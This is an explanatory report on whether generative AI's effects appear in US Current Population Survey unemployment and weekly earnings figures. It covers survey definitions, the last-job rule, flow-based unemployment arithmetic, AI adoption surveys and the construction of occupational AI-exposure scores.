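# Whether the effects of generative AI show in unemployment rates and weekly earnings from household surveys

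## What household surveys measure and what they show now

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Because such software can do part of the work of translators, programmers, clerks and many others, economists have been trying to find out whether it has put people out of work or held down their pay. Governments regularly publish figures on jobs and pay from household surveys, in which interviewers ask a sample of households about work, job search and earnings.

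The main household survey in the United States is the Current Population Survey (CPS). The Census Bureau conducts the interviews, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the results. The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Median pay for full-time employees was $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, up 1.5 per cent over the year, while consumer prices rose 3.5 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). To judge whether either figure reflects the effects of AI, it helps to know whom the interviewers question and what they ask.

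### How the survey sorts people

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the sample includes about 60,000 eligible households, or roughly 110,000 people. They come from about 800 of the roughly 2,000 areas into which the Census Bureau divides the country. The survey covers a population of about 276 million people aged 16 and over who are not in institutions or the armed forces, so each person in the sample represents about 2,500 people on average. Statisticians weight the answers so that the sample matches the population by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and state.

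A household that joins the survey in January 2026 answers every month through April, is not interviewed for the next eight months, answers again from January through April 2027, and then leaves permanently. Three quarters of the sample therefore carries over from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next, which makes estimates of change steadier than a fresh sample each time would.

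Interviewers ask what each person did in one particular week, usually the one containing the 12th of the month, and a computer program assigns an employment status from the answers. They do not ask people whether they are unemployed. Anyone who worked for pay or profit for at least an hour that week counts as employed, as does anyone away from a job because of illness, holiday or a strike. People without a job count as unemployed if they were available for work and had made at least one active effort to find it in the past four weeks, such as applying for a job or calling an employer. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them count as unemployed even if they have not searched. Everyone else is outside the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed.

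The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of the labour force. For October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) lists 7.068 million unemployed in a labour force of 170.683 million, a rate of 4.1 per cent. Interviewers do not ask about unemployment benefit, so receiving it does not affect whether a person is counted as unemployed.

The unemployment rate leaves out some people whom AI might plausibly hurt. A designer who loses a salaried job and does three hours of freelance work in the survey week is counted as employed. A translator who stops applying for jobs and spends the month on a training course is counted as outside the labour force, because the Bureau treats a course as a passive method of job search. In October 2026, about 6.0 million people outside the labour force said or implied that they wanted a job, and 4.8 million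 worked part time because their hours had been reduced or they could not find longer hours. The Bureau's wider rate, U-6, adds these part-time workers and people who want work, are available for it and have searched within the past year but not the past month. Applying its formula to the October figures gives just under 8 per cent.

Interviewers also ask why each unemployed person started looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* distinguishes people who lost a job, left a job, are returning to the labour force or are seeking their first job. These categories don't record why an employer ended a job, so a clerk replaced by software and a clerk whose firm went bankrupt are both classed as job losers and count equally in the official unemployment rate.

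### Occupation and the last-job rule

Since the survey has no questions about AI, researchers have to study its effects by occupation, which the survey does record. An employed person's occupation is that of their main job, the one with the most hours. An unemployed person's occupation is that of their last job, whatever work they are looking for now. A laid-off programmer who is applying for teaching posts is counted as an unemployed programmer, and a computer science graduate who waited tables as a student and now wants a programming job is counted as an unemployed waiter.

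Someone who has never worked has no occupation at all. The Bureau lists these new entrants separately and leaves them out of every occupation's unemployment rate, which it calculates as:

(experienced unemployed ÷ (employed + experienced unemployed)) × 100

"Experienced" here means only that the person has held a job before, so the category leaves out new entrants. In October 2026 there were 778,000 new entrants, about 11 per cent of all unemployed people. Leaving them out is a serious gap for this subject, because much of the worry about AI concerns people trying to get a first job.

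The rule also means that an occupation's unemployment rate falls when its unemployed workers take jobs in other occupations. Suppose an occupation has 950 people in work and 50 unemployed, a rate of 5 per cent. If 20 of the 50 take jobs driving delivery vans, they count as employed drivers, and the occupation they left has 30 unemployed out of 980, or about 3.1 per cent. Its unemployment rate has fallen by almost two points although no employer in it has hired anyone. An occupation can therefore have a low unemployment rate while it is shrinking, so anyone using these rates also has to look at employment.

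The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly figures only for broad groups, such as sales and related occupations, and figures for single occupations once a year. Researchers who want finer detail use the anonymised individual records, which the Census Bureau releases. Those records have used the same list of occupation codes since January 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Other technical documentation*, so the classification does not change in a comparison of the years just before and after ChatGPT's release, but it does in one that reaches back into the 2010s.

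### Three versions of a week's pay

Each month, interviewers ask about earnings only in households in their fourth or eighth interview, which make up a quarter of the sample and are known as the outgoing rotation groups. The two interviews are 12 months apart, so researchers can measure how pay changed for each person who answers both.

Usual weekly earnings are what an employee normally earns in a week at the main job before tax, including usual overtime, commissions and tips. Respondents may report their pay by the hour, month or year, and survey staff convert it to a weekly amount. Respondents decide for themselves what "usual" means, but if they ask, the interviewer defines it as more than half the weeks worked in the past four or five months. A cut in hours two weeks before the interview may therefore not show up in the figures. The earnings data exclude all self-employed people, including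 those who have incorporated their business, so they don't cover freelance illustrators and copywriters. Interviewers also don't ask unemployed people what their last job paid, so a person who loses a job drops out of the earnings data.

Each quarter the Bureau uses these answers to publish median weekly earnings for full-time employees, those who usually work 35 hours or more a week. It sorts the answers into $50 bands centred on multiples of $50 and estimates by interpolation where in its band the middle worker lies. The latest median of $1,232 is 14 per cent of the way through the band from $1,225 to $1,275. People tend to round their pay, so answers bunch at certain amounts, and the median tends to move more slowly when it lies in a band with such a bunch.

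Academic studies seldom use the official median. They usually compute a mean from the individual records, often of the logarithm of earnings, so that differences read approximately as percentages. They can include part-time workers, choose their own groups of occupations, and adjust for age or education. A mean can also change when the median does not. If five workers earn $600, $900, $1,200, $1,500 and $4,000 a week, the median is $1,200 and the mean is $1,640. A $1,000 raise for the best-paid worker lifts the mean to $1,840 and leaves the median at $1,200. If AI mostly raised pay at the top, the official median could therefore miss it. A mean from the public records could miss it too, because the Census Bureau caps very high earnings in those records to protect privacy. Because of these differences, a study and an official release can report different results for weekly earnings in the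 CPS and both be correct.

The third version comes from payroll records, which the Bureau collects every month from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. For October 2026 it reported average weekly earnings of $1,307.20 in the private sector, which is average hourly pay of $38.00 multiplied by an average week of 34.4 hours. This figure is a mean across all private-sector jobs, part-time as well as full-time, so a person with two jobs is counted twice. It rose 3.7 per cent over the year to October, more than twice as fast as the household median rose over the year to the third quarter. Part of the increase came from longer hours, since hourly pay rose 3.1 per cent.

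Mary Beech of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, compares household and employer surveys in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Payroll records measure the pay for a given job more precisely than people's own reports do, but the employer survey collects neither occupation nor demographic detail. Researchers studying particular kinds of work therefore have to rely mainly on the less precise household reports.

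### The path since November 2022

Unemployment was very low when ChatGPT appeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the monthly rate at 3.6 per cent in November 2022 and 3.4 per cent the following April, the lowest in two decades of data. The rate then rose slowly, passing 4 per cent in June 2024 and reaching 4.5 per cent in November 2025. It has since fallen, returning to 4 per cent in November 2026.

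The table shows the unemployment rate and median weekly earnings, both seasonally adjusted. The unemployment rate is for the middle month of each quarter. The last column gives earnings adjusted for inflation, in 1982–84 prices.

| Quarter | Unemployment rate (%) | Median weekly earnings ($) | In 1982–84 prices ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 3.6 | 1,081 | 362 |
| Q2 2023 | 3.6 | 1,108 | 365 |
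| Q4 2023 | 3.7 | 1,139 | 369 |
| Q2 2024 | 3.9 | 1,151 | 368 |
| Q4 2024 | 4.2 | 1,185 | 374 |
| Q2 2025 | 4.3 | 1,205 | 376 |
| Q4 2025 | 4.5 | no figure | no figure |
| Q1 2026 | 4.4 | 1,233 | 376 |
| Q2 2026 | 4.3 | 1,258 | 378 |
| Q3 2026 | 4.1 | 1,239 | 370 |
| Q4 2026 | 4.0 | not yet out | not yet out |

There is no earnings figure for the end of 2025 because a federal government shutdown stopped the October interviews.

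Median weekly earnings rose 14.6 per cent in cash terms between the end of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, but 2.2 per cent after inflation, or about 0.6 per cent a year. Real growth was faster before the pandemic, though how much faster depends on the starting point. Up to the end of 2019, real median earnings grew about 1.2 per cent a year from the third quarter of 2017, and about 2.4 per cent a year from the fourth, when the median dipped. The end point also matters, because growth from the end of 2022 to the second quarter of 2026 was about 1.2 per cent a year, twice the figure one quarter later. Any argument from this series that links AI to stagnant pay therefore relies heavily on one three-month drop in real earnings, from $378 to $370, and the Bureau will revise the seasonally adjusted earnings figures with its next release.

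The unemployment series is revised too, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics re-estimates its seasonal adjustment at the end of every year and updates the previous five years. The Bureau's *Unemployment rate 3.7 percent in November 2022* (2022) and *The Employment Situation* (2025), which put November 2025 at 4.6 per cent, each give a rate a tenth of a point above the current figure for that month. The rise between the two Novembers is 0.9 points in both the original and the current figures, but mixing an original figure with a current one gives 0.8 or 1.0.

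The survey also adopts new population estimates each January, so a change in the number of workers from one year to the next partly reflects a change in the estimated population. This applies to the fall of about 1 million in the labour force over the year to November 2026, which Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). That fall helps to explain how unemployment could drop while hiring was weak.

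Unemployment rose for three years after ChatGPT came out, then fell during a year in which AI systems became far more capable, so the table can be used to argue for or against an effect of AI. The FRED Blog, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, calls the slow rise without a recession exceptional and finds no obvious explanation, though it points to the odd sequence of a pandemic, a very large stimulus and the supply shocks of 2022. Effects confined to a few occupations are also hard to see in national totals. If AI had put 200,000 people out of work, the national unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 points higher, which is within its ordinary monthly variation. Beech concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market. The national totals cover everyone, so they provide no comparison with what the unemployment rate or median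 wage would have been in 2026 without generative AI.

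## What an AI effect would look like in these figures

Employers can respond to AI in several ways, and only some of them raise unemployment. A bank that buys software to draft routine letters might lay off clerks, stop replacing clerks who retire, cut everyone's hours, or pay the remaining clerks more because each now handles twice the work.

The table shows what each response would do to the official figures if nothing else changed.

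| Response | National unemployment rate | Unemployment rate of the exposed occupation | Average weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Rises until people find work or stop looking | Rises until then too | Rises if those laid off earned less than their colleagues, falls if they earned more |
| Fewer openings for experienced applicants | Rises, because searches take longer | Rises | Little change at first |
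| Fewer openings for first-time applicants | Rises if they keep looking | Hardly changes | Rises, because the average includes fewer beginners |
| Direct moves to other occupations | No change | Hardly changes | Depends on who moves and what the new job pays |
| Unemployed people stop looking | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Shorter hours | No change | No change | Falls |
| Lower hourly pay | No change | No change | Falls |
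| Higher hourly pay | No change, or a fall if employers also hire | Same | Rises |

An occupation's unemployment rate can fall because people have given up looking for work. Moves between occupations can make the harm from AI look larger than it is. Suppose an exposed and an unexposed occupation each employ 1,000 people, and 20 move from the exposed one to the other. The exposed occupation now employs 980 and the other 1,020, a gap of 40 although only 20 people moved. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, warn that such moves can enlarge the measured decline.

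Because the CPS interviews the same people a year apart, researchers can check some of these responses directly. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), a US research organisation, calculated how likely workers in highly exposed occupations were to be in a different or less exposed occupation a year later. It also found that the most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force and that their exit rate had been roughly flat since 2022.

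### Why pay could move either way

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible effects. If AI makes workers more productive, employers want more of them, which raises pay and eventually employment. If AI replaces workers, employers want fewer of them, and both pay and employment fall.

The same software can reduce or increase the demand for workers. Suppose an agency has ten translators who each produce ten documents a week, and a new program lets each produce 20. If customers still order 100 documents, the agency needs only five translators. If cheaper translation leads customers to order 300, the agency needs 15 and may have to raise pay to attract them.

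The effect can also differ between people with the same job title. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), tasks that a technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value. The same program could therefore hurt a translator who mostly writes first drafts and help a colleague who mostly checks legal wording.

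Chen and colleagues also argue that pay may respond before employment, because people cannot change occupation quickly. This argument seems more convincing for raises than for pay cuts. *Job Loss, Job Finding, and the Natural Rate of Unemployment*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, gives wage rigidity, the failure of pay to adjust, as one of two underlying reasons for unemployment. If employers are reluctant to cut pay, AI that replaces workers could raise unemployment without much change in the pay of those who keep their jobs. AI that helps workers could raise pay without changing unemployment.

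Weekly earnings also depend on hours. If someone who earns $30 an hour goes from 40 hours a week to 38, their weekly pay falls from $1,200 to $1,140. Even with a 3 per cent rise in the hourly rate, weekly pay would be about 2 per cent lower than before. A worker whose usual hours fall below 35 is no longer counted in the official full-time median.

### How slower hiring raises unemployment

Unemployment can rise without any extra layoffs. The textbook explanation starts with two monthly rates: s, the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs, and f, the share of unemployed people who find one. With a labour force of L people, U of them unemployed, s(L − U) people become unemployed each month and fU find work. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal:

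fU = s(L − U)

Solving for the unemployment rate, u = U/L, gives:

u = s / (s + f)

If 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 30 per cent of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2 per cent. If employers become slower to hire and only 27 per cent find a job each month, the rate rises to 0.01/0.28, or about 3.6 per cent. The rate of job loss hasn't changed, but the average search lasts 3.7 months instead of 3.3. Job losses alone would raise unemployment as much if the monthly rate of job loss went from 1 per cent to 1.11 per cent. Unemployment closes 28 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so about 63 per cent of the rise happens within three months and 86 per cent within six.

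The formula wrongly assumes that nobody enters or leaves the labour force and that all unemployed people have the same chance of finding work. Shimer (2007), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, still found a correlation of 0.99 between its results and the actual monthly US unemployment rate from 1948 to 2007. Changes in job finding accounted for about three quarters of the fluctuations in unemployment over that period, and for 95 per cent of the increases in the 1991 and 2001 recessions.

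A rise in unemployment with few extra layoffs is therefore not a distinctive sign of AI. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, attributes almost 80 per cent of the increase in a flow-based unemployment rate between January 2023 and February 2026 to lower job finding (*A Closer Look at the "Low-Hire, Low-Fire" Labor Market*, 2026). It considers this quite unlike a typical downturn, in which layoffs often rise early, but Shimer's results for 1991 and 2001 suggest that it is less unusual. Employers who hire less because of AI have the same effect on the job-finding rate as those who hire less because of high interest rates.

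People who give up looking for work are a bigger complication. Meng and Chen estimate that 45 per cent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, 24 per cent by finding a job and the other 21 per cent by giving up the search. Giving up lowers the unemployment rate just as finding a job does. If AI reduced monthly job finding by three percentage points and three more people in every hundred unemployed gave up each month, the unemployment rate would not change.

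The formula also leaves out people who move into work without being counted as unemployed first. They make up two thirds of people entering employment in an average month, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). Many are students, so a fall in graduate recruitment could reduce their numbers without increasing the number of unemployed people.

### Why a large local effect looks small nationally

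If AI raises unemployment by one point among the most exposed fifth of the labour force and changes nothing elsewhere, the national rate rises by 0.2 points:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

With the October 2026 labour force of about 171 million, that would be roughly 340,000 more unemployed people. AI would have to add five points to the unemployment rate of the exposed fifth to raise the national rate by one point. An effect on a smaller group would be even harder to see. If AI affected only young workers who made up a tenth of that fifth, or 2 per cent of the labour force, a five-point rise in their unemployment rate would add only 0.1 points to the national rate.

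This calculation assumes that the other four fifths are unaffected. If displaced office workers instead compete for jobs in shops and warehouses, and unemployment in the less exposed occupations rises by 0.25 points, the national rate would rise by 0.4 points, twice as much as before. The gap between the exposed and less exposed groups would widen by only 0.75 points, so a study that compares the two groups would find a smaller effect even though AI raised unemployment more.

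### Why shut-out beginners don't appear in the occupation's rate

Under the last-job rule, an occupation can stop hiring beginners and still have low unemployment. Suppose 100 trained programmers graduate in a year when no one hires junior programmers. Thirty have never had a job and count as new entrants. Forty worked in cafés as students and are looking for work, so they count as unemployed café staff. Twenty go back to café jobs, and the other ten return to university. None of the 70 unemployed graduates counts as an unemployed programmer.

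This can distort comparisons between occupations. Café work has little exposure to AI, so the 40 former café workers raise unemployment in the less exposed group. That narrows the gap researchers are looking for, and could make programmers seem to have done relatively well in a year when beginners could not find programming jobs.

The national unemployment rate does include new entrants, people looking for their first job. There were 556,000 of them on average in 2023, or 9 per cent of all unemployed people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. By October 2026 their share had risen to 11 per cent. The rise could reflect a loss of entry-level jobs to AI, but first-time job seekers also struggle when hiring slows for other reasons.

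### How much AI people use at work

The size of the effect AI could have had by now depends partly on how much people use it. Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter. It uses many of the CPS's questions, and its results on employment, hours and earnings are close to those of government surveys.

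Bick and colleagues found that 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026. The share of workers who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent.

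The researchers estimate those hours from workers' answers about how many days they used AI in the past week and roughly how long they used it on those days. The answer choices for both questions are ranges, such as one to four hours, so the researchers calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and take the midpoint.

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) estimates time saved by asking users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. It finds that AI saved 1.4 per cent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The growth seems to have come mainly from new users, because the saving per user barely changed. Users saved 5.4 per cent of their own hours in the same authors' *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), and dividing the latest saving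 by the share of weekly users gives 5.5 per cent.

Use is much heavier in some occupations. In computer and mathematical work, the share of hours assisted by AI rose from 9.2 per cent in late 2024 to 15.1 per cent in mid-2026, and the share of hours saved rose from 2.6 to 4.8 per cent. But figures for single groups are erratic. In business and financial occupations, assisted hours fell from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent in one quarter and returned to 5.2 per cent in the next, which probably reflects a small sample more than a change in working habits. Even in heavily affected fields some people do not use AI at all, and only about one detailed occupation in six has an adoption rate above 70 per cent.

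### How large an effect is plausible by now

As a benchmark for judging studies that find no effect, Meng and Chen use an extreme case in which employers turn every hour that AI saves into lost jobs. In that case, saving 2.2 per cent of hours would mean roughly 3.5 million fewer jobs. If everyone displaced were still looking for work, the national unemployment rate would be about two percentage points higher.

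Most people who lose a job find another, though, or stop looking. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026, the same losses come to about 0.05 per cent of employed people a month. That raises s in the steady-state formula from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. With f at 25 per cent, the San Francisco Fed's estimate for January 2026, the unemployment rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points.

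The extreme case is unlikely because workers may spend the time they save on other tasks, better work or longer breaks, and they may overestimate how much they save. *What is really happening to jobs?*, by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), says that only 5 per cent of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported any effect of AI on employment, with as many gains as losses. Reported use is therefore more consistent with an effect on the national unemployment rate of a few tenths of a percentage point or less than with one of several points.

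The effect of AI could still be larger than time savings suggest. Only people with jobs answer the survey's questions about AI at work, so the answers leave out the hours saved when software takes over an entire job. Respondents may not notice AI built into other software, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their adoption figures as a lower bound. Employers may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs.

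Time savings also indicate how large any effect on pay could be. If employers passed the whole 2.2 per cent on to workers, a full-time employee on the median wage of $1,232 a week would earn about $27 more. In computer occupations, where savings are about twice as large, the increase could be close to 5 per cent. If a study finds much larger average gains, they probably have another cause or come from a benefit of AI that these questions don't measure, such as better work in the same number of hours.

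## Deciding which occupations are exposed to AI

To compare occupations, researchers score each one by how much of its work AI could do, which economists call its exposure. They then assign that score to everyone whose main or last job was in the occupation. A high score does not mean that a job will disappear.

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in about 900 occupations. It lists nearly 19,000 tasks and the abilities each occupation requires.

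### Four ways to score an occupation

In 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a score of occupations' exposure to AI, based on the abilities each job requires. Eckhardt and Goldschlag explain the method in *AI and Jobs*, their Economic Innovation Group study. Felten's team took a list of common AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and paid about 2,000 online gig workers to judge how closely each one related to each ability in O\*NET. The team added up these judgments to score each ability, then averaged the ability scores for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in the job. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners score near the top, and dancers and construction helpers near the bottom. The score is only relative, so it doesn't measure what share of anyone's work AI could do.

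Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors rated tasks instead of abilities in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model judged whether a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They put a task in class E0 if it could not, E1 if the model could do so alone, E2 if it would need extra software, and E3 if it would need to handle images. The usual score is:

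(E1 tasks + 0.5 × E2 and E3 tasks) ÷ all tasks

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, with six in E1, eight in E2 or E3 and six in E0. If E2 and E3 tasks get half credit, its score is 10/20, or 0.5. With no credit for those tasks the score would be 0.3, and with full credit it would be 0.7. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that no data can settle how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. Their index combines ratings from seven newer AI models and adjusts them to observed use. It classifies fewer workers as exposed than Eloundou's index does with half credit, but more than Eloundou's does when only E1 tasks count.

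Eloundou's ratings also describe the technology of early 2023, when the raters assumed a model that could read 2,000 words at a time and knew no recent facts. Researchers were still using them in 2026, and according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), users don't always mention the scores' limitations.

Other researchers start from records of what people ask AI to do. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used records from Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. They count a task if it appears often enough in work-related use and Eloundou's team judged that a language model could speed it up. Tasks that Claude carries out on its own get full weight, and tasks on which it assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time they take. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75 per cent, while 30 per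 cent of workers are in occupations that score zero. Tasks that Eloundou's team put in E0 in 2023 are excluded, however often people use AI for them.

Microsoft researchers have also matched conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to work activities. Scores based on chatbot conversations depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of US employment but 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of employment and 0.7 per cent of conversations. A low score may therefore mean that AI can't do the work, or that people in the occupation use another product or none.

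Each of these scores gives an occupation one number for a given version of the data. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) instead score each occupation at four stages: the machine learning that came before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models that can work through long problems, and agents that carry out whole jobs on a computer. They date the start of widespread use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents. The average score across occupations rises from about 12 out of 100 before chatbots to about 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents.

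### A tax preparer's score, step by step

Dominski and colleagues first had an AI model split each O\*NET task into smaller parts and estimate how long each part takes. For every part at every stage, three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then assessed how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish the part alone to a professional standard, and whether a person would keep an advantage, for instance because the law requires a person. The table shows the answers from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for preparing a tax return, at the agent stage.

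| Part of the task | Share of time (%) | Time AI could save (%) | AI could finish it alone | Person keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20 | 50 | Yes | No |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Enter data into tax software | 20 | 70 | Yes | No |
| Review the completed return | 15 | 65 | Yes | No |
| Communicate with the client | 12 | 30 | No | Yes |
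| Authorise the return for submission | 8 | 35 | No | Yes |
| Whole task | 100 | 55 | 80% of time | 20% of time |

The task's score is the average of the time saved, the share AI could finish alone, and the share on which people have no advantage:

(55 + 80 + (100 − 20)) ÷ 3 = 71.7

The same model's scores for the earlier stages are 13.7, 19.2 and 42.7. Nearly all of the rise from 42.7 to 71.7 comes from four answers changing from no to yes on whether AI could finish a part alone. Time savings contribute little, rising only from 48 to 55 per cent.

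To score the occupation, the researchers average each task over the three models and then average the tasks, giving more weight to those that more workers report doing. Suppose the tax return task scores 72 and tax preparers have only two others, which score 50 and 20. If 90, 60 and 30 per cent of tax preparers report doing these tasks, the occupation's score is:

(0.9 × 72 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 20) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 56

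If the same sum gave 14 for the period before chatbots, exposure would have risen by 42 points. Dominski and colleagues use this rise, not the level, to compare occupations. They compared both measures with AI use reported in the Real-Time Population Survey. Across 141 occupations, the correlation with use was 0.71 for the rise and 0.57 for the level at the agent stage. A version of Eloundou's much simpler score reached 0.73, and a 2023 version of Felten's reached 0.70. The staged score therefore predicts AI use no better than these two, and its main advantage is that it can change as the technology does. Each of the three scores leaves about half of the variation in use between occupations unexplained.

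### Matching scores to the survey's occupation codes

O\*NET and the CPS classify occupations differently, so researchers need a conversion table, or crosswalk. Dominski and colleagues merged 923 O\*NET occupations into 832 codes of the government's standard classification, then merged those into the 526 census codes that the CPS uses. Where several occupations share a census code, the code gets their average score, so people who do quite different work can get the same score. Thirteen codes, mostly catch-all categories such as "sales and related workers, all other", have no score.

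The method of conversion can also affect the scores. Eckhardt and Goldschlag tried averaging the scores of occupations that share a census code, and breaking occupations into tasks and rebuilding them under the new codes. They tested both methods on Felten's score, which they could convert more precisely from its ability scores. The simple average came closer to the more precise conversion.

A further problem is that the census occupation codes changed in January 2020. Computer operators, for example, had their own category only until the end of 2019. In the raw records, employment in such an occupation drops to zero in January 2020 even if nobody lost a job. Studies that start in 2020 avoid this problem but have no pre-pandemic years for comparison.

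To include earlier years, many researchers use IPUMS, a data project that recodes every year's answers into one set of categories. Dominski and colleagues used 451 of these categories, of which 409 correspond to a single new census code and cover 82 per cent of the monthly records since 2020. The other 42 combine two or more codes. Within a combined category, the most and least exposed codes typically differ by about 5 points in exposure, but in a tenth of cases they differ by nearly 16 points or more, which is larger than the typical spread across all occupations.

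### Who counts as exposed

Exposed workers differ from other workers in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The table compares the quarter of occupations where Dominski and colleagues found the smallest rise in exposure with the quarter where they found the largest. The figures are for 2023, with pay in 2020 dollars.

| | Smallest rise in exposure | Largest rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Workers (millions) | 32.4 | 41.1 |
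| Bachelor's degree or higher (%) | 11.3 | 62.8 |
| Hourly pay ($) | 20.8 | 46.0 |
| Under 30 (%) | 32.2 | 18.9 |
| Part-time (%) | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| Women (%) | 40.8 | 47.5 |
| Unemployment rate (%) | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Exposed workers are also more likely to be able to work remotely, so remote work is another possible explanation for changes in their jobs. This profile is new, since earlier measures of automation identified lower-paid people in repetitive jobs as exposed, according to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026).

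Many exposed workers, however, are clerks without degrees. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers rank just behind programmers in Massenkoff and McCrory's scores. Dominski and colleagues' list of the ten occupations with the largest rise in exposure includes software developers, who earn $52 an hour and mostly have degrees, and medical transcriptionists, who earn $14 and mostly do not. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that median pay rises with exposure up to a score of about 0.5 out of 1 and then falls. An average for exposed workers therefore combines people with very different prospects, so gains for developers could hide losses for clerks.

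According to Brookings, a US research organisation, several clerical occupations rank low on current AI use but high on potential exposure. A study that scores occupations by use could therefore put them in the comparison group, while one that scores them by potential could put them in the exposed group.

### Choosing what to compare

Eckhardt and Goldschlag sort occupations by exposure into five equal groups, or quintiles, and compare the most exposed group with the others. Massenkoff and McCrory compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent who have an exposure score of zero. Groups are easy to understand, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and occupations just below it count as less exposed even if AI can do nearly as much of their work.

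Dominski and colleagues avoid cut-offs by using the score itself. They estimate how much more an outcome changed for each extra 12 points of increase in exposure, roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation. This uses every occupation, but it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that going from 10 to 22 points has the same effect as going from 60 to 72. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a theory that employment might react only once AI reaches every task in a job. If so, a straight-line estimate could miss large effects in a few highly exposed occupations. It is therefore useful to try several cut-offs, as Massenkoff and McCrory did, from the middle of the ranking up to the most exposed 5 per cent.

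The comparison group matters as much as the cut-off. Roofers and dishwashers are clearly less exposed than accountants, but their jobs also respond differently to recessions and interest rates. Comparing accountants with other office workers removes some of those differences but leaves less variation in exposure. Differences within 22 broad occupational groups account for only a quarter of the variation in Dominski and colleagues' measure.

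Researchers also have to decide whether each occupation or each worker counts equally. If every occupation counts equally, 6,000 proofreaders matter as much as 1.8 million software developers, and a handful of survey answers from proofreaders can change the result. Weighting by employment avoids this and shows what happened to the average exposed worker. The weights should use employment at the start of the period, because later figures would give less weight to occupations that shrank, and the study is trying to measure that change.

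Exposure scores fixed in 2023 cannot have been influenced by later events in the labour market, but they don't reflect what newer AI can do. If a newer model updates the scores by answering the same questions, the changes reflect both changes in AI and differences between the rating models. Dominski and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same models rate all four stages with the same questions. But those models did the rating in 2026, so information about the job market since 2023 may have affected their answers.

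### How much results depend on the score

Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis with five measures from four research papers: Felten's score, the human and GPT-4 versions of Eloundou's, ratings by an older OpenAI model, and a score based on the overlap between AI patents and job descriptions. The results were broadly similar. With two of the measures, both based on ratings by AI models, unemployment rose more among the most exposed workers than among others, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

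This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the measures may share a flaw. According to *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Felten's and Eloundou's scores largely capture how much cognitive work a job involves. If so, studies that use either score mostly compare office work with manual work, and anything else that affected office work after 2022 would affect the results from both scores.

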